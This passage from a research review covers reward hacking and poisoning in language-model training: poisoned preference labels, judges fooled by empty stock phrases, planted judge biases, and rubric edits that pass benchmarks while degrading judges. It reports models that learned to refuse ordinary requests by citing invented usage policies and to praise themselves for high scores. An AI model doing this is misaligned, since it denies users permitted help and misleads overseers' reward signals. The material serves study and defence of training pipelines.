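A single annotator would label enough comparisons to carry out the 0.3% attack, but could do so only if they happened to be assigned the right ones. When Wu and colleagues gave attackers access to less of the data in the robot and Atari tasks, the attacks' success fell fairly slowly.

They also tested defences that remove unusual or high-loss examples, or randomise labels during training. None had a significant effect in the language-model test, even with only 0.3% of labels flipped. Randomising labels helped more with recommendations, where it cut the success of a 10% attack from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion. *Best-of-Venom* (2024), which studied attackers who add their own comparisons, also found that trying to detect the poisoned data was ineffective. Its experiments used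 the preferred answers to train both the language model and the reward model, and using separate data for each reduced the attack's effect. Researchers have also reported backdoors in language models trained on automatically checked answers, so moving to automatic checks doesn't remove the risk altogether.

Hahm and colleagues had similar results with alignment tampering. To detect it, they looked for prompts whose answers fell into two clusters, one scoring higher than the other. This test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased model and two for an ordinary one, but the false positive rate for individual prompts was 56%. They also tried three reward models designed to resist reward hacking. The bias still reached 100% with one of them. It reached only 59% and 67% with the other two, but the answers also improved much less. Repeatedly collecting new labels on the trained model's answers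 slowed the growth of the bias by the fifth round, but also reduced their quality.

Wu and colleagues recommend spreading the labelling over many annotators and taking a majority vote on each pair. If four of 70 annotators are malicious and pairs are assigned at random, the malicious annotators control about 5.7% of single labels. They would control about 0.7% of the outcomes if three different annotators voted on each pair, and about 0.07% if five did. Labelling would cost three or five times as much. Voting wouldn't help against alignment tampering, because the honest majority prefers the biased answers.

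## Experiments with language-model judges as the reward

When a language-model judge supplies the reward directly, it scores each answer as the model writes it, tens of thousands or more in a run, and any scoring mistake immediately affects the reward. These mistakes can't be found before training by inspecting a stored dataset, as flipped preference labels in principle can. In the experiments below, the rubric or reference answer is sound and unaltered, but the judge applies it wrongly.

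### Why training finds a judge's mistakes

A language-model judge scores text written by the agent, which may include claims about the work as well as the work itself. A thermostat's formula, by contrast, uses a thermometer reading, which the agent can affect only by changing the temperature. Suppose the agent ends a list of artefacts with a line saying that the answer meets every requirement. A program that counts the artefacts returns the same number as before, but a language model asked whether the list is complete may give a different score.

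Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true reward + bias + noise

As with preference labels, random noise in a judge's scores tends to average out, but bias doesn't, because it depends on features of the text. If a judge adds 0.5 to every answer that praises itself, corrections for random error won't remove that bonus.

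Training then makes a rare scoring error common. The model writes many different answers, and eventually one happens to contain something the judge scores too highly. The learning algorithm makes similar answers more likely, so the judge rewards more of them. This can happen without the model having any understanding of the judge.

### A training run that collapsed

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found an extreme case of this when one of their training runs failed. The run trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 30,000 questions with known answers. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model about ten times larger. It was given the question, the reference answer and the smaller model's response, and only had to check whether the response matched the reference.

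During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions, and 94% of its responses were the same stock phrase, an introduction to reasoning with no reasoning after it. Nearly all the rest were similar phrases. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct. A small penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent the collapse.

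To find out whether other judges had the same weakness, Zhao and colleagues tested ten responses that contained no answer. Some were only punctuation, and the others were stock phrases that introduce a solution. They paired each response with thousands of general-knowledge and mathematics questions from five collections, and counted every acceptance as a false positive. The table compares these errors with the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a standard human-labelled test of judging.

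| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one collection | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Multi-sub RM, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |
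| Master-RM-7B, retrained by Zhao and colleagues | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to whether it has this weakness. Qwen2.5-72B and the retrained judge differ by less than a percentage point on VerifyBench, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts two-thirds of the empty responses and the retrained judge accepts almost none. A developer who chose between them by accuracy could easily have picked the one that ruined the training run.

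A larger judge isn't necessarily safer either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted fewer empty responses than those with 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the response they are supposed to mark. As a partial check, they removed the question from the instructions so that the judge had nothing to solve. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average false-positive rate fell from 88% to zero on school arithmetic and from 79% to 3% on harder mathematics. It fell only from 62% to 50% on a collection of open-ended reasoning questions, for which a judge often needs to see the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

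### Retraining the judge

Zhao and colleagues started from 160,000 graded answers that another team had used to train Multi-sub RM. They then asked GPT-4o-mini to solve problems step by step and kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually just restates the task. They added 20,000 of these fragments to the data, all labelled wrong, and trained two judges on the combined set. None of the ten test responses appeared among the fragments.

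The smaller judge is the Master-RM-7B in the table. The larger, with 32 billion parameters, accepted 0.8% of the empty responses on average and 5.4% at worst. The new examples didn't make the judges noticeably more likely to reject genuine answers. Master-RM-7B agreed with human markers almost exactly as well as Multi-sub RM did.

Multi-sub RM is a useful comparison because it was trained from the same Qwen2.5-7B model on the same 160,000 answers, but without the fragments. Ordinary training as a judge had already cut the false-positive rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, so the fragments account for only the remaining improvement. That improvement still matters because reinforcement learning can find and exploit even rare false positives.

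The remedy is promising, but Zhao and colleagues go too far when they conclude that developers can safely use these judges in training. They tested the judges on fixed responses and report no new training run with either one. A model in training would keep producing new text, which could include other phrases that fool a judge. When the researchers searched a collection of 1.5 million sentences and words for phrases similar to the known ones, they quickly found others that GPT-4o accepted, including one that it accepted on half of the arithmetic problems. They also leave open whether phrases from the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the work, would have a similar effect.

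### Judges that reason before scoring

Zhao and colleagues tried having judges reason step by step five times and taking the majority verdict. The average false-positive rate fell from 67% to 51% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 13% to 40% for Qwen2.5-7B. Voting works less well when the voters make the same mistakes, as five runs of the same judge tend to do.

Those judges had no special training in how to reason about a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges to do so and then used them as the reward for open-ended tasks, where no reference answer exists. Since nobody can measure the true quality of such answers directly, they appointed a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge. Its scores, from 0 to 9, served as the true reward throughout the experiment:

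1. The gold-standard judge scored about 164,000 answers.
2. Smaller judges, built on Qwen3 models, learned to reproduce those scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning.
3. Three language models trained for up to 1,200 steps with one of the smaller judges as their only reward.
4. The gold-standard judge scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

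If the smaller judge's scores rise while the gold-standard scores fall, the model is exploiting the smaller judge. This happened with every judge that scored without reasoning. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either. Giving one of these judges a rubric for each prompt, written by the gold-standard judge, raised its agreement with the gold standard from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but the models trained with it still ended up with low gold-standard scores.

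With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The judges' agreement with the gold standard beforehand didn't predict this difference between reasoning and non-reasoning judges. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed slightly less well (85.9) than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge (87.8).

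Liu and colleagues then inspected 100 answers from one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests. The answers consistently cited a made-up usage policy that forbade the request, then added an assessment praising the refusal. The gold-standard judge gave these refusals high scores, even though its instructions already contained rules against manipulative answers. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, without success.

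In a sense, this is the opposite of constraint loosening. The judge's criteria reward harmlessness, so refusing a forbidden request counts as good behaviour. The model earned the reward for refusing by persuading the judge that a constraint existed when it didn't.

The high scores held up under another automatic evaluator, the widely used Arena-Hard benchmark, in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The trained Llama model scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but 39.1% on hard prompts. A version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers came second only to o3 in both categories, with 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Its answers included invented requirements. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own and then marked down the competing answer for not meeting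 them.

The reasoning judges' success held up when the judge, prompts and scoring method changed, but not when a person read the outputs. The other two models trained with the same kind of judge did not do nearly as well on Arena-Hard. The result is still a serious problem for anyone who uses a second language model to check the first, because two judges that agree on a score may share a weakness.

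This design explains why the gold-standard scores did not reveal the problem. They can expose a mistake that only the smaller judge makes, but not one that both judges make. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges that never saw the gold-standard judge's reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter version agreed with the gold standard almost as well as the one that had seen the reasoning (85.1 versus 85.9), but models trained with it exploited it and got low gold-standard scores. The researchers conclude that an effective judge needs access to the reasoning. Another explanation fits at least as well. A judge that learns to copy another's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, so a model that learns to exploit the copy can exploit the original too.

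Longer reasoning may still make exploitation harder to find. Judges that wrote about 40 tokens of reasoning led to more severe exploitation than those that wrote about 200. But the judges that wrote nearly 1,000 tokens led to the invented policies, so more reasoning changed what the model exploited without stopping the exploitation.

### Planting a known bias

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to say which one a model is exploiting or when it started. Wang and colleagues got around this by planting a single known bias in each training run. Their test environment, called CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the answer against the rubric, and the other looks only for one feature of the text:

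reward = rubric score + α × b

Here b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The size of the bonus, α, was 0.5 in the main experiments. The researchers recorded the two parts separately, so they could watch the bonus grow while the rubric score stalled or fell.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, following detailed instructions and answering health questions, and planted four biases in each, which favoured particular words, warm closing phrases, a fixed layout and self-praise. They counted exploitation as having begun when the bonus for a favoured feature had raised the average reward by a set amount and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. Because any threshold is arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the starting step that came up most often.

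Six of the eight runs led to exploitation. The model never adopted warm closings when following instructions or the fixed layout when answering health questions, probably because it rarely wrote that way in those tasks.

| Task | Planted bias | Exploitation began at step | Range over the 12 thresholds | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health questions | Warm closings | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
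| Health questions | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | Fixed layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares good and poor answers from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio above 1 means that the feature appeared more often in good answers than in poor ones. Within each task, the lower the ratio, the later exploitation began. This is probably because a feature that tends to accompany good answers spreads along with them, so the model soon collects the bonus. When a feature tends to accompany poor answers, their low rubric scores slow its spread.

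All the biases earned the same bonus, but once the model had found them, it exploited some faster than others. In five of the six runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps, the exception being the fixed layout. When Qwen3-4B was simply asked to produce each feature, it used the particular words every time and praised itself 95% of the time, but produced the layout only 66% of the time. Changing the bonus made little difference. With α at 0.3, 0.5 or 1, the layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of the high-scoring answers.

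Self-praise, the bias that took longest to find, did the most harm. On a separate test of instruction following, the original model scored 31.7, a model trained without a planted bias scored 33.3, and the model that learned to praise itself scored 23.7. On health questions, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. Arena-Hard scores were again misleading, at least for instruction following, where the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the model trained without a planted bias scored 8.5.

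These results come from a single small model, and the rubric judge that gives the "clean" score is also a language model with biases. The link between the odds ratio and the starting step is based on only six cases, so it is a reasonable hypothesis that needs testing on other models.

### Predicting which loophole comes first

CHERRL measures exploitation as it happens. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict it before training, using flaws that the judges already had. They reasoned that a flaw can affect training only if the model writes something that triggers it and the judge then accepts the result. They multiply the two rates to get a number they call exposure:

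exposure = responses per step × share that fit the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that makes up 2% of responses and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. A pattern that makes up 1% and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of about 2.3. The policy should learn the first pattern sooner, although the second is more likely to mislead the judge when it appears.

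Lyu and colleagues tested 14 families of empty or misleading answers to mathematics problems, using seven judges and a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. On its own, the model wrote such answers in only 19 of nearly 175,000 responses, so the researchers taught it to write them at controlled rates before the main training. They then looked for the first pattern whose share of accepted wrong answers rose by at least five percentage points and stayed up.

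Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six runs, and the pattern the model wrote most often came first in only two. A pattern usually took hold after the judge had rewarded it a few hundred times, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the time this took.

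The 14 patterns had replaced about a quarter of the model's preparatory examples, so its starting point was far from normal. In six further runs, the researchers used only two patterns, which made up 3% to 4% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two components predicted different winners, and exposure predicted correctly in all six runs.

A judge's accuracy was again a poor predictor of whether the model would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the model's answers, yet the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. That judge had been developed from a less accurate one, at 93.3%, which the model exploited in only one run.

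The model learned to exploit the judge only on hard problems, which it had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. On problems it had solved five to seven times in eight, it did not learn to exploit even patterns with high exposure. The difference arises because GRPO gives extra weight to an isolated success. An empty answer that the judge accepted counted about 2.6 times as much on the hard problems as on the easy ones. The common practice of training on problems solved between 20% and 80% of the time would still include some of the hard ones.

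Exposure is limited as a warning because it covers only patterns that someone has thought to test, and it predicts only the first one to take hold. In several runs, another pattern took over later, usually one that the judge accepted more often. Fixing one flaw may also just lead the model to exploit another. When the researchers blocked one pattern by rule, another took hold, and in three out of four runs exposure correctly predicted which one.

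It is also unclear how often a model would start with enough exposure without being taught the patterns. In the three control runs without taught patterns, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. But the run that collapsed for Zhao and colleagues had no such preparation, so some combinations of model and judge need none.

Lyu and colleagues' figures give some indirect support to the retrained judge. The lowest exposure at which any pattern took hold in the main runs was 1.92. A judge that accepts 0.1% of empty responses would reward only about 0.26 per step of 256, even if the model wrote nothing else. At the retrained judge's worst rate, 2.9%, about a quarter of the model's output would have to be empty to reach an exposure of 1.92. The comparison is rough because the threshold comes from a different model and different judges, and it applies only to the kinds of response that Zhao and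 colleagues tested.

### Leaving the judge less to decide

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* describes a method called RLR³, which takes many decisions away from the judge instead of retraining it to make them better. The method is for questions about images, where some criteria have an exact answer and others don't.

For a criterion with an exact answer, such as the time shown on a clock, a language model only copies the value from the response, and a program compares it with the correct value. The language model never sees the correct value, so it can't supply one that the response left out. For the remaining criteria, a language model judges the response and gives no, half or full credit. It sees the response and a written reference but not the image, because with the image it might work out the answer and give credit for something the response never stated. Zhao and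 colleagues removed the question for much the same reason.

The method also marks each criterion in the rubric as essential or additional, and it gives zero reward to an answer that fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of the essential ones. In the medical rubric imagined earlier, a short, correct answer without the dosage warning scored 7 out of 10. If the warning were essential, that answer would score zero, so a model could no longer make up for omitting the warning with points from other criteria.

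The researchers first trained the judging model on verdicts from several stronger models, and it reached 95.0% accuracy on individual criteria. They then compared RLR³ with ordinary training on automatically checked answers. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B with each method on three sets of questions and tested it on 15 benchmarks. The average score was 76.4 with ordinary training and 77.7 with RLR³ for the first set, 76.4 and 78.1 for the second, and 77.4 and 78.2 for the third. The best result was 4.7 points above the original model.

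These gains are modest, and for each method the researchers reported the saved version that scored best on the same 15 benchmarks, which inflates both results. Benchmark scores are also only indirect evidence about exploitation. The researchers report more relevant evidence from separate audits of the judging model, which produced fewer false positives on failed responses, with no loss of accuracy, when it wasn't given the correct values or the image and a program did the checking. The method still depends on a judge for every criterion that a program can't check, and Liu and colleagues' models learned to mislead their judge on criteria of this kind.

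### Telling a planted bias from a natural one

If a model starts praising itself during training, its developers will want to know whether someone tampered with the judge or whether the judge had always rewarded self-praise. They first have to notice the change. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent to detect such changes. It can open a training log at any step, count features of the text and run its own calculations. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not to the separate bonus.

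The better of the detector's two versions found exploitation in all six CHERRL runs and placed its start an average of 20 steps from the reference step. The largest error, 82 steps, came in the run with the fixed layout, where exploitation began gradually and was hard to date. Simpler monitors, which judged a few answers at each of 16 points without comparing them over time, missed exploitation in three of the six runs. Because all six runs contained exploitation, the test doesn't measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm.

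The detector estimates when exploitation began and describes the habit behind it, but doesn't explain why the judge rewarded it. A log of answers and total scores isn't enough to identify the reason. Suppose two judges each add 0.5 for self-praise, one because an intruder told it to and the other because of how it was trained. If the judges agree on every score, a model will learn the same thing from both and leave the same kind of log. Developers therefore need something to compare the log with. None of these studies tested how to tell such judges apart, but their results suggest several comparisons.

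The most direct way to check whether the judge was altered is to rescore a sample of logged answers with a trusted copy of the judge and its original instructions. If answers that praise themselves no longer get higher scores, something changed the judge that was used in training. If they still do, the bias was already in the trusted copy. This test works only if the developers kept such a copy and can vouch for it. A company that rents its judge from a supplier may have no version from before the supplier's changes.

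Developers can also score a fixed set of answers at regular intervals during the run. The model's own answers change as it learns, so their scores could rise for many reasons, but a lasting rise in the scores of the fixed answers must come from the judge or its settings. In a hosted service, the cause could be a routine update or tampering. A judge altered before the run would give these answers steady scores, so it helps to measure its false-positive rates beforehand, as Lyu and colleagues did, and keep them for comparison.

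Comparing a judge with other judges gives weaker evidence of whether a bias was planted. A bias that appears in several unrelated judges is more likely to be natural, as with the empty responses that misled models from several companies. But a natural bias can also be peculiar to one judge, and can even vary by subject within that judge. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted one of the empty responses on 58% of the problems in one mathematics collection but on none of the general-knowledge questions. A crude planted rule like CHERRL's would add the same bonus in every subject, which might reveal it, although a careful attacker could make the bonus vary just as much as a natural bias.

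A loosened constraint would be harder to notice. All the planted biases in CHERRL reward something that appears in the text, and the detector works by finding features that become more common. If the judge for the medical rubric instead began awarding the 3 points for a dosage warning to answers without one, the model would gradually stop giving the warning, and no new phrase would appear to draw attention. Rescoring with a trusted copy of the judge would reveal tampering here too, but it wouldn't expose a judge that had always awarded the points when the warning was missing. To catch that flaw, someone would have to delete the warning from answers that contain it and check that the score falls by 3.

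## Experiments on incomplete or altered rubrics

A judge can apply every criterion in its rubric correctly and still reward poor answers if the rubric leaves out a criterion or includes a wrong one. Retraining the judge doesn't help then, because the error is in the rubric.

Rubrics are easy to get wrong because developers need so many of them. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model reads the reference answer to each medical or scientific question and writes 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Checking every rubric by hand would cancel out much of the labour this method saves. Commercial models such as DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 are also trained with rubric-like criteria, according to technical reports cited by Shan and Shao, though the reports often give little detail.

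### Points for saying more

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions, each with its own rubric. During training, the answers were judged by gpt-oss-120b, which agreed with a panel of three leading models on 92% of criteria. The panel then compared the trained model's answers to 500 questions with the original model's. It preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it did not.

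The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

To explain this, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort nearly 13,000 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a particular fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the absence of a fault, such as a false statement, carried 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could be misleading or padded.

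After training, the model's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the share of presence criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. For disclaimers alone, the share rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed, so the model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it said more.

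The scoring method makes this worse. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, so an answer can lose the points for accuracy only once. For example, if a rubric gives 10 points for each of nine facts and 10 points for having no errors, a careful answer with five of the facts and no errors scores 60, while a longer answer with eight of the facts and four false statements scores 80. If the rubric instead subtracted 10 points for each false statement, the careful answer would score 50 and the longer one 40.

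### A missing prohibition as a loosened constraint

Leaving a prohibition out of the rubric has the same effect on the reward as setting its penalty to zero. The formal account of loosening showed that when a penalty is lowered, the best policy's task return either stays the same or rises, and so does its number of violations. In the medical results, points for content rose as accuracy and relevance fell, which fits this pattern.

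If someone tampers with a rubric, a developer can find the change by comparing it with a trusted copy. But if the rubric was incomplete from the start, there is no complete version to compare it with, so someone has to notice that an answer with a serious fault still scores well.

Rubrics that put so little weight on faults would also make an attacker's changes hard to notice. According to Mahmoud and colleagues' figures, the trained model's answers earned 42.7% of the available points. Without any of the absence criteria, the same answers would have earned about 42%, so someone watching only the average reward would probably not notice that those criteria had been removed.

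The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that unbalanced rubrics caused the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training set-up only once, and they did not retrain a model with more prohibitions, which would be the natural test. The judges without rubrics also had criteria. Their instructions listed the qualities in the table and included a rule to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. The result therefore shows a conflict between the rubrics and these instructions, which explicitly favored qualities that the rubrics mostly left out.

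Results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, are more mixed. The trained model's score on those rubrics rose from 0.21 to 0.32. When the panel judged without the rubrics, the average overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41, and the panel preferred the original model on 57% of the questions where both methods gave a clear winner. The smaller decline is consistent with Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, since absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight in the physicians' rubrics, but it could also reflect the different questions.

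Overall quality fell roughly half as much with the stronger judge as with GPT-4o-mini, which makes more grading errors. The remaining fall is what one would expect from the rubrics themselves.

Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a warning signal that needs no outside judge, but it can't detect what the rubric leaves out because it measures only how well the model has learned the rubric. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and compare the probability of those answers with and without the rubric. As training succeeds, the two probabilities move closer together. This signal closely followed the panel's rubric scores and showed when training with the weak judge had stopped helping. With the strong judge, it kept improving until the end of training, although the panel judging without rubrics preferred the original model.

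### Criteria that reward a wrong answer

A rubric may also contain a mistaken criterion. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One question asks for a single figure for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents report no prevention trials, so an honest answer has to explain that they don't support any figure.

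The language model that wrote the rubric treated the absence of trials as a probability of zero. Its rubric gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0% and deducted points for any expression of uncertainty. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36. The rubric penalized answers for respecting a limit on what they may claim, which goes further than omitting the limit.

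In the full test, 11 language models each wrote rubrics for 150 such questions. One model then read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well. Qin and colleagues counted a rubric as exploited if this answer scored at least as high as an honest one and made a claim that the evidence didn't support. Depending on the model, 8% to 26% of the rubrics were exploited. Opus 5 had the lowest rate, but it also wrote the attacking answers and checked them for unsupported claims, so its lead over the other models is less certain.

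For comparison, the researchers tested rubrics that faithfully followed an answer key stating which claims the evidence allows. None of these failed on the 45 hardest questions, while every model's own rubrics failed on at least 36% of them. The checker used the same answer keys to decide whether an answer was dishonest, which makes the zero failure rate less impressive, but the result does show that a sound rubric was possible for these questions.

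### Altered rubrics that pass their benchmark

Developers often revise a rubric and then test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of answer pairs for which people have recorded which answer is better. If the judge still agrees with the human labels, the new rubric goes into use. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, show that a changed rubric can pass this test and still mislead the judge elsewhere. They call the effect rubric-induced preference drift and define it by two conditions:

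target agreement with the new rubric < target agreement with the old rubric − τ

benchmark agreement with the new rubric ≥ benchmark agreement with the old rubric − ε

Agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer as the human label. The target is the set of questions on which the developers will use the judge. τ is how large a loss of agreement on the target must be to count as drift, and ε is the small loss developers would tolerate on the benchmark.

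In the experiments, an editor could change only the rubric's text and had small samples from the benchmark and the target. The judge, the questions and the answers stayed the same. The largest effect was in a harmlessness test with Qwen3-14B as the judge. Its accuracy on the target fell from 0.826 to 0.547, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Its accuracy on the benchmark rose from 0.686 to 0.706, so a developer would have seen a modest improvement.

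The other three tests showed smaller losses, of 4.6 to 9.5 percentage points. The altered rubrics also affected judges they had not been designed for. In the harmlessness test, the same rubric reduced the target accuracy of Gemma 3 27B from 0.822 to 0.605 and that of DeepSeek-V3 from 0.731 to 0.543.

Ordinary revision rarely does this much harm. When Ding and colleagues improved rubrics using the benchmark alone, target accuracy fell by at most 4.7 points in three of the four tests. In the fourth, it rose by 2.4 points, whereas the deliberate change had lowered it by 27.9. Developers who revise rubrics in good faith may therefore cause some drift by accident, but the largest losses came from deliberate edits.

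Two language models and a group of people compared the altered rubrics with the originals without knowing which was which, and they favoured the altered versions. The judge was therefore probably not just confused by bad writing. The comparison was small, with 30 evaluations from each source in each test. One of the two models, DeepSeek-V3, had also written the altered rubrics and may have preferred its own style. People's preference for the altered versions is more useful evidence, because it suggests that an ordinary review of the text would not have caught the problem.

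### From the judge to the trained model

Ding and colleagues next used the judge to produce preference labels and trained language models on them with DPO. They did this for two of the four tests: one of helpfulness, where the judge had lost 9.5 points of accuracy, and one of harmlessness, where it had lost 7.1. They did not train models for the test where it had lost 27.9 points.

DeepSeek-V3 then compared models trained with the altered rubrics against models trained with the originals. On target questions, the former won 40.2% of the comparisons for helpfulness and 41.7% for harmlessness. Using DeepSeek-V3 again is a weakness, but separate reward models gave similar results. These win rates show that a fairly small loss of accuracy in the judge moderately reduced the quality of the trained models.

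The models also did worse on the benchmark's own questions, where the judge had kept its accuracy. Models trained only on those questions won 43.1% of helpfulness comparisons and 33.7% of harmlessness comparisons. Models trained on both sets won 23.9% of harmlessness comparisons on the benchmark.

This is possible because accuracy measures how many errors a judge makes, but not whether they favor a particular kind of answer. Suppose two judges each get 30 pairs out of 100 wrong, so both score 70% on the benchmark. The first makes scattered errors, which largely cancel out in training. The second picks the shorter answer in all 30, and a model trained on its labels learns to write shorter answers.

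### Reweighting in either direction

In Ding and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness examples, the altered rubrics tightened a limit on how to do the task, rather than loosening it, and made the task itself count for less. The altered helpfulness rubric favoured short answers so strongly that the trained model gave one-word replies where a brief explanation would have been better. The altered harmlessness rubric treated refusing as the safest course, and the trained model turned down harmless requests.

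The fall in the judge's accuracy also doesn't show whether its choices shifted towards recklessness or caution. If people prefer a careful, useful answer, a judge disagrees with them whether it picks a reckless answer or a needless refusal. The experiment is good evidence that changed wording can shift the balance between criteria while the judge still passes a benchmark. Nothing in the method obviously prevents an editor from shifting the balance towards recklessness, but these examples don't demonstrate that.

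Tightening one criterion can still loosen another. In the medical rubric imagined earlier, a long answer with the dosage warning scored 8, and a short one without it scored 7. If someone raises the points for brevity from 2 to 4, the short answer scores 9. The warning is still worth 3 points, but a model would now score higher by leaving it out. Only the relative weights matter in a weighted rubric, so a developer looking for a loosened constraint has to check every criterion that competes with it.

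A direct test of loosening would weaken one criterion, train a model, and measure both its task performance and how often it broke that criterion. Ding and colleagues report overall preferences, which combine the two. In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a judge that rewards compliance with harmful requests can undo a model's safety training. This is a more extreme change, because it reverses a constraint instead of loosening it.

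### Voting, examples and second benchmarks

Ding and colleagues tried three common remedies: giving the judge a few correctly labeled examples, taking a majority vote among three different judges, and requiring the altered rubric to pass a second benchmark as well. The table shows how many percentage points of target accuracy the judge still lost.

| Test | No remedy | Correct examples | Majority vote | Second benchmark |
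| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness (Ultra-Real) | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Helpfulness (Ultra-Creative) | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Harmlessness (SafeRLHF-RMB) | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| Harmlessness (Anthropic-SafeRLHF) | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

Voting among the three judges helped little because they all followed the same altered rubric. Voting might work better if each judge used a rubric written by a different author, but Ding and colleagues did not test this.

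The second benchmark did not help in the test with the greatest damage, where the altered rubric passed both benchmarks and kept its full effect of 27.9 points. It did help in the other three tests. Adding benchmarks gives an attacker more conditions to meet, but it protects the target only if the new questions resemble the target's.

Checking the judge on the target would be more reliable. Ding and colleagues assume that developers can't do this, although their editor needed a small target sample to find the damaging changes. A developer with a similar sample could use it to check the judge. With 50 labelled pairs, the standard error of the judge's accuracy is about 7 points, so a fall of 27.9 points would stand out. The developer would need nearly 500 pairs for a fall of 4.6 points to reach two standard errors. Labelling that many for every kind of question the judge is used on could become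 expensive.

### Repairing a rubric before training

Developers can look for omissions in their own rubric by attacking it before a model does. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, an automatic method that alternates between attacking a rubric and repairing it. In one example, an answer correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia. The first rubric checked only the name of the capital, so the answer got full marks.

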